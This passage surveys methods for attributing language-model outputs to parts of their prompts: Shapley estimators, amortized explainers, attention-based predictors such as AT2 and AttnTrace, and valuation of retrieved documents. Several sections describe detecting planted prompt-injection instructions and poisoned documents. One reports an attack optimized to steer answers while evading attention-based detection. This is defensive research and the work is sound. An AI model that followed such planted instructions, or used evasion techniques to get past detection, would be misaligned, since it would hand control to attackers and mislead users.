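The conversion formula uses only coefficients for sets with an odd number of players. Estimating the coefficients for AB, AC and BC in the contract game is therefore unnecessary for computing Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) bases a method called OddSHAP on this fact.

Any value function splits into an odd and an even part. With $S^c$ for the players not in $S$, the two parts are

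$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so it adds nothing to a Shapley value. If adding player $i$ raises the even part by some amount in one order of the players, adding $i$ in the reverse order lowers the even part by the same amount. These changes cancel because the Shapley value averages over all orders.

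This also explains why Covert and Lee could reduce KernelSHAP's error by pairing every mask with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired masks split the regression into independent fits for the odd and even parts, so the even part can't affect the scores.

OddSHAP runs the model on paired masks, fits boosted trees to the results and uses ProxySPEX to find the largest interactions among odd numbers of players. It then discards the trees' estimates and uses a regression with KernelSHAP's weights to fit new coefficients for those interactions and all the single players. If the masks include every coalition, OddSHAP returns the exact Shapley values, even if the trees chose the wrong interactions.

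The regression uses about one term for every ten masks, so with 400 sentences it needs more than 4,000 masks to include any interactions. With fewer, it returns the trees' own Shapley values. With 10,000 masks, which would take about 4.9 GPU-hours, it can include 600 interactions. The regression's own running time grows with the cube of the number of masks, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when there are many more masks.

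OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight benchmark games but came second on the only language game, in which DistilBERT rated 14-token excerpts from film reviews. The excerpts were short enough to compute exact Shapley values for comparison. Each estimator in the table used 1,440 of the 16,384 possible coalitions.

| Estimator | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
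| Trees without correction | $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| KernelSHAP-style regression | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| OddSHAP | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Trees with correction | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The last method, RegressionMSR, applies the correction that ProxySHAP later extended to interactions. The correction reduced the trees' error by a factor of almost 12. Without it, the trees did worse than a regression with no interactions, so a surrogate that predicts masked outputs well may still give inaccurate Shapley values.

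Adding interactions to the regression, as OddSHAP does, reduced the error by 40 percent here. With 10,000 masks, it reduced the error at least sixfold on every game, but for 14 tokens, 10,000 masks is 61 percent of all coalitions.

### How sparse language models are

The evidence for sparsity comes largely from the number of coefficients that SPEX finds, which may depend more on SPEX than on the model. On film reviews, the number fell from 370 in the shortest group to 82 in the longest, while R-squared fell from 1.00 to 0.71. It more likely fell because SPEX missed many small interactions in longer reviews than because those reviews involve fewer. On the longest HotpotQA prompts, the 73 coefficients SPEX found left 37 percent of the variation unexplained.

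The longest film reviews may also make the model look sparser than it is. DistilBERT normally accepts at most 512 tokens, and some of the reviews have more than 1,000 words. If the software cut these reviews off at the limit, the remaining words could not affect the rating.

Fumagalli and colleagues found evidence against sparsity when they ran SPEX with 100,000 masks on their benchmark games. For the tree-based models, interactions among more than five players were negligible. For DistilBERT and an image classifier, these interactions accounted for a significant part of the variation, and the coefficients had a long tail of small values. A competing estimator that treats all interactions among five or more players as zero had an error of $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ on the DistilBERT game, more than twice the error of permutation sampling.

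The four papers share several authors, so their findings are not independent. In the R-squared tests, the generative models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their prompts had at most 128 sentences or about 1,000 words. The prompts also asked for the shortest possible answers. None of the experiments tested a large model writing a long answer from a long prompt.

Repeated information can make these methods give wrong Shapley values even when R-squared is high. In the earlier example of an instruction planted in five passages, where any one copy is enough to change the answer, the Fourier form has a coefficient of −1/32 for each of the 31 nonempty sets of copies. Each copy's Shapley value of 0.2 is the sum of 0.0625 from its own coefficient, 0.125 from the six triples that include it and 0.0125 from the set of all five. A surrogate that drops the triples because their coefficients are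 small would lose most of the score. With 20 copies, each of these coefficients would be about one in a million in size, and almost no random mask would remove all the copies. The surrogate could then predict the output correctly for nearly every test mask and still give every copy a score of zero.

Long responses are also likely to have less sparse Fourier transforms. Log-probabilities add up across sentences, and so do their Fourier coefficients. If 20 sentences rely on different facts, the whole response may have about 20 times as many large coefficients as each sentence. Fitting a separate surrogate to each sentence avoids this and requires no extra model runs.

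## Training a separate model to predict Shapley values for text

An *amortized method* does most of its computation once, by training a neural network (the *explainer*) to predict scores from the input, instead of fitting a new surrogate to each prompt. The explainer then scores a new text in one pass, sometimes along with one or two runs of the model being explained. This works only if patterns learned from some texts carry over to others. In restaurant reviews, for example, the word "bland" probably lowers a sentiment classifier's rating almost everywhere it appears.

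### Two kinds of training signal

One way to train an explainer is to compute Shapley estimates for a set of training texts and have the explainer reproduce them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, skip the estimates and train on masked outputs. Each training step draws an input and a mask, runs the model on the coalition $S$ that the mask keeps, and adjusts the explainer's predictions $\hat\phi_i$ to reduce

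$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\Bigr)^2.$$

KernelSHAP minimizes this same error, with masks drawn from the same distribution. Suppose the explainer predicts 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for passages A, B and C of the contract game. With only B and C present, $v$ is 0 but the predictions add up to 0.45, so training lowers both. With only A and B present, $v$ is 1 but the predictions add up to 0.90, so training raises both. Jethani and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible explainer trained on enough data predicts the exact Shapley values if its predictions satisfy efficiency.

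To enforce efficiency, FastSHAP shifts all the predictions by the same amount:

$$\hat\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(N)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

The predictions above could have started as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, which add up to 0.15 less than the required total of 1, so each gets another 0.05. This shift never increases the total squared error, which here falls from 0.059 to 0.052. It can make individual scores worse, though. B's score rises from 0.30 to 0.35, further from its true value of 1/6. The shift doesn't change the ranking. It requires running the model on the full and the empty prompt.

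Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables and images. After about two and a half hours of training on one image dataset, it explained 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds, compared with 18 hours for KernelSHAP.

### An explainer for text classifiers

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, trained an explainer to predict Shapley values because sampled scores for text were unstable. They explained BERT classifiers on Yelp restaurant reviews and on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with tokens as the players. When they ran KernelSHAP twice on the same Yelp review, with 200 masks and different random seeds, the two token rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.16, and the top-five lists shared about one token. Agreement fell as the text got longer, and the drop was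 already clear at 20 tokens. Part of the reason is that a review of more than 200 tokens has more unknown scores than 200 masks can determine.

Averaging 25 permutations gave much more stable scores, so Yang and colleagues used these as the reference. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Method | Two runs, Yelp | With reference, Yelp | With reference, MNLI | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
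| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123 |
| 25 permutations | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 |
| Trained explainer | – | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 |

Computing the reference scores takes most of the compute. Yang and colleagues computed them for 25,000 Yelp reviews at 184 seconds each, or about 1,280 GPU-hours in total. About 5,000 reviews, or 255 GPU-hours, would have been enough for good results. For MNLI, they used 9,815 sets of scores that other researchers had already published.

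The explainer uses a BERT model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its context, and a linear layer to turn each vector into a score. The same layer applies to every token, so the explainer can handle texts of different lengths. Training minimizes the squared difference between the explainer's scores and the reference scores.

The explainer's rankings were about as accurate as those from three permutations on Yelp and two on MNLI. Three permutations would take about 22 seconds per review, so the explainer saves a lot of time, but neither set of rankings is very accurate. When Yang and colleagues removed the explainer's top-ranked tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell more than when they removed those ranked highest by KernelSHAP with 200 masks, but less than with 2,000 masks.

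Users with enough compute for some model runs can combine the predictions with new permutations. With two permutations added, the correlation on Yelp was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two permutations alone. With five, the gap was smaller, at 0.71 compared with 0.69. The published algorithm adds the prediction to the sum of the estimates from $m$ permutations but divides by $m$ instead of $m+1$. This doesn't change the ranking, but with two permutations it makes the scores about 50 percent too large.

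Yang and colleagues also tried FastSHAP, which reached correlations of only 0.18 and 0.23. GPU memory limited them to small batches and 32 masks per text, so the low correlations may reflect those limits rather than a weakness of training on masked outputs. All their experiments used BERT-type classifiers.

### Why noisy training scores can be enough

Computing 25 permutations for every training text may be unnecessary. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that an explainer can learn accurate scores from very noisy ones, as long as the errors average to zero.

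In the contract game, a single random order gives B a score of 1 with probability 1/6 and a score of 0 otherwise. Suppose the training set has many prompts like this one, each scored with a single order. An explainer that minimizes squared error will predict the average score for such prompts, 1/6, which is B's exact Shapley value even though no training score equals it. If the training scores came from leave-one-out instead, the explainer would learn to predict 0 no matter how much data it had.

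In general, if $\tilde\phi$ is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values $\phi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2+\text{noise}.$$

The noise term doesn't depend on the explainer, so training on noisy scores has the same optimum as training on exact ones. Noise still slows training, and very high noise can make it fail.

Covert and colleagues tested this on images divided into 196 patches. The explainer's predictions were much more accurate than the scores it was trained on, even when those scores came from only 512 KernelSHAP masks per image. For datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, training an explainer also gave lower errors than running KernelSHAP on each image with the same total computation. Training on scores from a biased estimator gave poor results, as expected from the theory. FastSHAP was about as accurate as training on noisy scores with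 equal computation.

None of these experiments used text. Each image had only one noisy score per patch, so the trained model had to average across similar images. Long prompts may give it fewer similar examples to average over, because the same sentence can be crucial to one question and irrelevant to another. Covert and colleagues also found Banzhaf values harder to predict because their scale varied from input to input. Log-probabilities of whole responses also vary in scale, so Shapley values computed from them may be harder to predict too.

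### Spending more model runs on poor predictions

An explainer can be accurate on average and still make large errors on particular texts. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) try to detect these texts and use more computation on them. The two warning signs they propose are disagreement among 20 explainers trained with different random seeds and the output of a second network trained to predict the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a sampled estimate.

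If the warning sign exceeds a threshold, the method runs 12 permutations and takes a weighted average of the sampled and predicted scores. This average can be more accurate than either set of scores alone. For example, if the sampled scores have three times the squared error of the predictions and the errors are uncorrelated, an average that gives the predictions a weight of 3/4 has a squared error a quarter lower than that of the predictions alone. The method sets the weight using held-out data, separately for each level of the warning sign.

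For a 100-token text, 12 permutations take 1,201 runs. If one text in five exceeds the threshold, the average is about 241 runs per text. Users can therefore set an average budget in advance by choosing the threshold.

The language tests used a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews and a RoBERTa classifier that detects toxic text in the Toxigen dataset. Keeping the half of the texts with the lowest predicted error reduced the explainer's mean squared error from 0.11 to below 0.07 on Yelp and from 0.032 to below 0.007 on Toxigen. Selecting texts by the second network's predictions worked almost as well as selecting them by their true errors. On Toxigen, replacing the suspect predictions with sampled scores alone increased the error, while the weighted average reduced it. On Yelp, extra runs for 20 percent of the texts raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.2 to just over 0.3.

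That correlation is still low, well below the 0.61 that Yang and colleagues reported on Yelp. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained on only 2,000 texts, with 12 permutations each. They also measured accuracy against KernelSHAP with about 8,000 masks, and Yang and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.63 between two runs at that setting. Some of the apparent error therefore probably comes from the KernelSHAP values used as the reference.

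The second network learns from sampled scores, so it may flag a text because those scores are noisy rather than because the prediction is bad.

### An explainer for images and text

The November 2026 study *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* trains an explainer, Seq2SHAP, for models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Its value function, movement toward the text-only answer, is

$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\emptyset)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S).$$

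Here $p_S$ is the probability distribution over possible answers when only the players in $S$ are present, $p_{\text{text}}$ is the distribution without the image, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The players are the words or word pieces of the question and regions of the image, which the software removes by blocking attention.

An image can take up more than a thousand tokens, but the games in the study have far fewer players. For most of the models, the researchers shrank each image to at most 160 pixels on its longer side and grouped the patches into roughly 16 regions. In one set of checks on 32 examples, the games averaged 25 players.

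Seq2SHAP takes each token's internal vector from the middle layer of the model being explained. A small transformer turns these vectors into scores, averages the scores within each image region, and shifts them as FastSHAP does to enforce efficiency. Unlike a separate BERT model, this explainer uses some of what the explained model computed for the input, which may help its scores reflect that model rather than the text.

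Although Seq2SHAP builds on FastSHAP, it trains on KernelSHAP estimates from 512 stored masks per example. The study proves that for a fixed set of masks, minimizing the FastSHAP loss is equivalent to minimizing a weighted distance to the KernelSHAP solution, so the two training signals contain the same information. Storing the estimates avoids running the large model again during training. In practice, Seq2SHAP uses a different loss, which matches the direction of the text scores and the image scores separately, along with the overall balance between text and image.

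The training set for the main explainer had roughly 9,750 examples, which implies about 5 million runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. At the measured speed, those runs would take about 22 hours on one GPU. The trained explainer then takes 0.13 seconds to explain a new example, a 187-fold speedup over KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks, which takes 23.4 seconds.

The main accuracy check compared summary scores, each roughly the average text score plus the average image score. Seq2SHAP's summary scores had a correlation of 0.99 with KernelSHAP's on both test sets, one of which came from a dataset the explainer had not trained on. But KernelSHAP with only 200 masks did slightly better and took 3.3 seconds, so Seq2SHAP's speedup over an adequate alternative is closer to 25-fold. A high correlation between summary scores also doesn't establish that the individual scores are right.

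There is less evidence on individual scores. Players that barely affected the output got scores about as close to zero as under KernelSHAP, and pairs of players with nearly the same effect got more similar scores than under KernelSHAP. Depending on the tolerance, the first check covered 5 to 22 players and the second covered 38 to 239 pairs.

The study also used the summary score to tell wrong answers from right ones. On images that contradict common sense, the score achieved an AUROC of 0.835 across nine models (0.5 is chance). On two ordinary datasets, its AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B was only about 0.63. In another experiment, searching for instructions that lowered the score corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers, while a fixed instruction corrected 7. The search scored up to 38 instructions per question, which would have been slow without an explainer.

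### From classification to open-ended responses

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so an explainer can produce one set of scores for each label. A chat model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and each is a new target. The explainer therefore has to take the response as an input and learn how the scores depend on it. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* outlines but does not test an extension in which each response token has its own game and all the games share one set of masks.

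Explainers that score each token separately partly solve the problem of variable length, because they accept inputs of any length that the underlying network can process. But the published tests covered short classification texts and games with a few dozen players, not hundreds of sentences. Generating training data for long prompts would also take a lot of compute. For the 400-sentence prompt and the 70-billion-parameter model, 100 permutations take 19.4 GPU-hours, so 5,000 such prompts would take 97,000 GPU-hours. Using one permutation per prompt, as the work on noisy scores suggests, would cut the total to about 970, but it has not been tested whether scores that noisy are good enough for long text.

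An explainer can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. A separate network that takes only the text as input would give the same scores even if the new model relied on different passages. Yang and colleagues note that each model needs its own training set. They tested an explainer on a different kind of text, but with the same classifier. The explainer was trained on Yelp reviews, and its scores on movie reviews had a correlation of about 0.50 with the reference, slightly better than KernelSHAP with 100 masks. The vision-language study fine-tuned several models but used KernelSHAP to score them afterward, so it doesn't show how well an old explainer would have worked.

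Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry trained a predictor for open-ended responses, but instead of Shapley values it predicts the effects of removing text, using attention weights as input.

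## Learning which attention heads predict the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' predictor, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns only one number for each attention head in the model being explained. It needs no separate network to process the text, because a transformer already computes attention weights as it generates a response.

### What an attention weight records

When a model writes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a date gets a weight of 0.3, the head multiplies the date's value vector by 0.3 before adding it to the sum that the head passes on. The weight doesn't show what that vector contains or whether later layers use the result. Because the weights must add up to 1, the head distributes them even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) observed in *AttnTrace* that the weight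 within a passage tends to land on a few tokens, such as periods.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens. The usual shortcut is to average them, which counts every head equally. Suppose that in the contract example one head finds the facts needed for the answer and puts 0.50 of its weight on passage A and 0.20 each on B and C. Another head favors recent text and puts 0.05 each on A and B and 0.70 on C. (These weights are invented.) The averages are 0.28 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.45 for C, so C ranks first only because it is the last passage, while the first head alone would rank A first.

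Real heads also differ in how much they matter. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* that the average attention a head gives to a relation between words does not necessarily relate to the model's performance. They suggest that models develop redundant heads during training.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

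In 2019, Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that the weights could often be changed without changing the output much. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight predicts the effect of setting that weight to zero, but that gradients predict it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one.

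That dispute was mostly about small classifiers with a single attention layer. For attribution, the narrower question is whether the weights predict the effect of removing text. In the tests described earlier, plain averages of the weights did well for some models and poorly for others. Because the answer seems to depend on the model, there is reason to measure the effect of some removals and learn from them which heads to trust.

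### How AT2 learns its coefficients

AT2 first adds up each head's attention to each player. Let $\alpha^{\ell h}_{jt}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on prompt token $t$ when the model writes token $j$ of the target $Y$. Player $i$'s total for that head, averaged over the target's tokens, is

$$a_i^{\ell h}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}\;\sum_{t\in i}\alpha^{\ell h}_{jt},$$

and its score is a weighted sum over all heads:

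$$s_i=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_i^{\ell h}.$$

The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew 32 masks for each of 2,000 examples, keeping each player with probability 1/2. They blocked attention to the removed players and recorded the log-odds of the original target. AT2's prediction for a mask is the sum of the remaining players' scores. All coefficients start equal, which amounts to averaging over the attention heads. Training then adjusts them to raise the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured log-odds across each example's masks.

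Because the masks are sampled uniformly, the scores that maximize this correlation over all masks are proportional to the Banzhaf values of the log-odds. AT2 can only approximate these values because it uses the same thousand or so coefficients for every prompt. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so AT2 scores can rank the passages within a prompt, but they don't add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, and a score of 2 may mean different things in different prompts.

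During training, each player was a single token. A random mask removes all of a 25-token sentence only about once in 34 million draws, so the coefficients were fitted to prompts missing some tokens from nearly every sentence but almost never a whole sentence. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which is a good estimate of the effect of removing it only if the tokens' effects roughly add up.

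### AT2 against surrogates fitted to each prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They compared it with average attention, gradients, and ContextCite-style surrogates fitted to each example with 32 to 256 masks. On both the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score, AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients and was comparable to surrogates that used many masks. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. AT2 also worked well with sentences as players, although it was trained on tokens.

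These two measures suit AT2 because both test the effect of removing text, which AT2 is trained to predict. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* cautions that both tend to favor methods based on removal. It reports linear datamodeling scores of 0.83 to 0.94 for ContextCite on two 8-billion-parameter models, a fairly high standard for AT2 to match.

The training examples didn't have to resemble the test examples. Coefficients learned from Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, did about as well as those learned from the test task. But the coefficients do have to come from the model they will be used on. The largest ones were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama. MadryLab, the MIT group behind AT2, offers trained coefficients for a few popular models.

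In the experiments on reasoning text, the players were parts of the written reasoning and any context, and the target was a sentence of the final response. With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 was again comparable to the surrogates on DROP and a set of opinion questions, including when its coefficients were learned on a separate set of exam-style problems.

Shortening the prompt based on these scores can also improve answers. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, asking again with only the passages AT2 ranked highest improved answers more than asking again with only those ranked highest by 32-mask surrogates. AT2 had trained on HotpotQA in this test. Its advantage probably comes from pooling 64,000 masked runs, whereas each surrogate had only 32.

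### When the training pays for itself

Fast attention software does not store the attention weights because the full table would be very large. AT2 needs only the rows for the target's tokens, and it can recompute them from the model's saved internal vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, recomputing them took less than half as long as a forward pass and an eighth as long as a backward pass. If it took half as long as a forward pass on the 70-billion-parameter model, the 400-sentence prompt would take under two GPU-seconds, compared with 56 for 32 masks.

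Training takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. Dividing that by the number of passes another method needs per prompt gives the break-even point:

| Alternative | Passes per prompt | Prompts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 32 masks | 32 | 2,000 |
| Surrogate, 256 masks | 256 | 250 |
| Leave-one-out, 400 sentences | 401 | 160 |
| 100 permutations, 400 sentences | 39,902 | 2 |

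The last two rows compare computation only, because those methods estimate different quantities. AT2's half pass barely changes the figures. A prompt counts once no matter how many sentences its response has, since one set of masks covers them all.

The table assumes all passes are equally long. A surrogate that deletes the removed text processes only half the prompt in each pass, which would double its break-even point to 4,000 or 500 prompts. Training on prompts a quarter as long as the ones being explained would divide the break-even figures by four. With 10,000-token prompts and the 70-billion-parameter model, training would take about 62 GPU-hours, roughly as much as running 100 permutations on three prompts.

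A service that explains 10,000 answers a day would save enough compute within hours to make up for the compute used in training, even compared with surrogates fitted on 32 masks per answer. A researcher with 50 prompts would do better to fit surrogates, unless someone has already published coefficients for the model. Each new version of the model may need new coefficients, and the savings would then have to make up for another round of training.

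### AttnTrace: better averaging without calibration

AttnTrace, from August 2025, averages attention equally over all heads, without learning coefficients or measuring the effect of any removal. Within each passage, it averages the weights of only the five tokens with the most attention, because Wang and colleagues found the other weights noisy. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40 percent of the passages, and averages the results.

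The subsets are for prompts in which several passages can each lead to the same response on their own. A head that attends to such passages splits its weight among them. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest weight, which is $1/m$ when $m$ relevant tokens have identical keys. With five copies of a planted instruction, each could get at most 0.2. A random 40 percent of the prompt usually contains fewer copies. If a head gave all its weight to the copies, each would get about 0.46 on average in the subsets that include it.

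The main tests were the ones TracLLM used. The top three datasets in the table contain planted instructions, and the bottom three contain planted false documents. For each method, the table shows what fraction of the five passages it named were planted.

| Dataset | Average attention | AT2 | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
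| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Seconds per output | 0.7–3.3 | 1.1–4.0 | 96–645 | 5.8–44 |

AT2 beat plain averaging on planted instructions but lost to it on planted documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that attention was spread too thinly across the copies and that the useful heads differ from task to task. If the heads do differ, AT2's coefficients transfer less reliably than its own tests suggested. But the table measures success at finding planted text, not at predicting the effect of removing text, so it doesn't directly contradict those tests.

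When two planted texts worked only in combination, AttnTrace found 98 to 99 percent of them, compared with 91 to 98 percent for TracLLM, and took about a sixteenth of the time. When each document contained three copies of an instruction, removing the five passages AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate from 77 percent to 1 percent.

In an experiment that bears on the older dispute, Wang and colleagues optimized a planted text to produce the attacker's answer while attracting as little attention as possible. The attack still worked in at least 94 percent of cases, and AttnTrace found the text every time. Writing text that controls the answer without attracting attention appears to be much harder than changing the attention weights directly, as Jain and Wallace did, although the experiment tested only one type of attack with one planted text per prompt.

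For responses from closed models, Wang and colleagues used the attention of Llama 3.1 8B in place of the model's own. Recall stayed between 87 and 92 percent for text planted in prompts to six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitution works for an instruction that would sway almost any model, but this is weaker evidence that it works for ordinary passages, which another model might use differently.

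### Attribution while the model is still reasoning

In April 2026, Kang, Han and colleagues applied the same idea to models that reason in writing about an image (*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*). Their method, VSTREAM, treats regions of the image as players and each step of the reasoning as a target. It groups similar patches into regions, typically 16 to 128 of them, so that a player is more likely to be an object or a block of text than an arbitrary square.

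The training closely follows AT2, using 2,000 examples with 32 masks each, one coefficient per head and a correlation loss. It took about 4.5 hours on one GPU, and 1,000 examples were enough to reach over 90 percent of the final accuracy. After the model finishes a step, a background process scores the regions while the model writes the next step. Scoring takes about 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 1.7 to 3.1 seconds for methods that use gradients or internal activations.

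The table gives the range of averages across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 |
| VSTREAM | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 |

Random scores should have a rank correlation near zero, but here they reached about 0.3, which suggests that something other than the quality of the scores raises this measure. Transfer between tasks looks worse when measured from that baseline. Coefficients from math problems scored 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for coefficients from documents. Kang and colleagues say most such pairs keep 75 to 90 percent of the performance, but this pair kept only 58 percent of the improvement over the random baseline of 0.32. Training on a mixture of tasks removed the problem.

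VSTREAM is meant to detect reasoning that is no longer grounded in the image, but it is less reliable on such reasoning. It was trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. On wrong answers, the match between predicted and actual effects dropped about a fifth of the way into the reasoning. Kang and colleagues treat this drop as a possible early warning, but a user would have to run real removals to detect it. Unstable scores alone were a usable signal. After 30 percent of the reasoning, they separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

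### Newer architectures and agent transcripts

AT2 assumes that every layer has attention weights covering the whole prompt, but this isn't true of many recent models. Most layers of Google's Gemma 4 attend only to the previous 1,024 tokens. Many layers of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 use linear attention, which produces no weights to read or block. In November 2026, *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues) tested AT2 on both families, using System One models, which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing text, and the ordinary chat models they are built on.

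They then changed AT2 step by step into their own method. The table shows how often human annotators had marked the top-ranked unit as evidence, averaged over eight models and 3,279 questions. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the fourth row replaces the attention from the last token and the fifth adds it back.

| Version | Top unit is marked evidence |
|---|---|
| AT2, all layers with attention weights | 46.8% |
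| Only layers that see the whole prompt | 56.0% |
| Training on the removal of one unit at a time | 63.1% |
| Attention from the few tokens before the last one | 83.5% |
| Both positions, with separate coefficients | 85.4% |

The position from which the method reads attention mattered more than the training. A classifier's answer comes from the last token of the prompt, but the tokens just before it have probably already collected much of the evidence. This may be less of a problem for written responses, since AT2 averages attention over all their tokens.

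Agreement with annotators measures relevance rather than influence. On the largest Gemma-based classifier, Jevidence picked evidence the annotators had marked 90 percent of the time and leave-one-out only 78 percent, even though Cheng and colleagues had trained Jevidence to predict leave-one-out scores. When they put a wrong number into the question, Jevidence's picks hardly changed, while leave-one-out's agreement with the annotators fell sharply. That stability is useful for finding citations but less reassuring for explaining the model's answer, because the model may have used the text differently when the number was wrong.

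Agent transcripts cause a different problem. In an example from *Tokengeist*, an airline assistant promises a full refund based on the customer's illness and an insurance record it looked up earlier. A single pass of attribution puts most of the weight on a recent message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. On one set of transcripts, AT2 found only 21 to 23 percent of the original sources in a single pass. Applying AT2 again to each turn it found raised this to 88 or 89 percent. Plain averaging also reached 88 or 89 percent this way, so most of the gain came from working backward rather than from the learned coefficients. The reference answers, which language models produced with some human checks, record where information came from rather than what would happen if it were removed.

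### Influence that the scores miss

AT2's scores add up across players, so they cannot represent redundancy. A head that attends to dates will attend to both copies of the contract's signing date, and AT2 will probably give each copy some credit, which is better than the zeros from leave-one-out. But AT2 also predicts that removing both copies does twice as much damage as removing one, when in fact removing only one does no damage.

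Attention totals also miss information that travels through other tokens. If the model has already carried the signing date from an earlier passage into its representation of a later one, the response may attend only to the later passage. The masked runs in training include this indirect effect, but the attention totals cover only the direct step from the target to each player, so no choice of coefficients can recover the indirect path.

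The scores are also a poor guide to whether a part of the prompt makes an answer more or less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a model attends to whatever helps it predict the whole range of likely next tokens, not just the token it ends up writing. In the earlier example, the contract gives 30 days and the amendment gives 60. For a one-token answer, the model computes its attention before choosing the token, so AT2 would give the same scores for "30" as for "60", even though the Shapley values for the two answers had opposite signs.

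One could train for Shapley values instead of Banzhaf values by drawing masks from KernelSHAP's distribution and using FastSHAP's loss. This would take two extra runs per prompt to make the scores sum to the correct total. AT2, Jevidence and VSTREAM did not try this. It might not work well, because Shapley values depend heavily on nearly empty prompts, while AT2 takes its attention weights from the full prompt.

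## Valuing retrieved documents in retrieval-augmented generation

Exact Shapley values are most practical for prompts built from search results. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search engine finds documents related to the user's question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Each document is a natural player because deleting one leaves the others readable and there are usually only a few. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, cite a count in which Google's AI Overviews linked to four or five sources on average and at most 33.

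Documents also have owners, and people who read an answer on the search page have less reason to visit the owners' sites. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites an estimate that clicks on ordinary search results are 62 percent lower when an AI Overview appears. If search companies are going to pay publishers, they need a rule for dividing the money. Efficiency matters more for this than for highlighting text, because the shares have to add up to the total.

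### The price of valuing every document

Ten documents form 1,024 coalitions. If each document is a 100-token passage and $v$ is the log-probability of the original answer, evaluating every coalition takes about three GPU-minutes on the 70-billion-parameter model and 20 GPU-seconds on an 8-billion-parameter one. This is practical for checking a few disputed answers.

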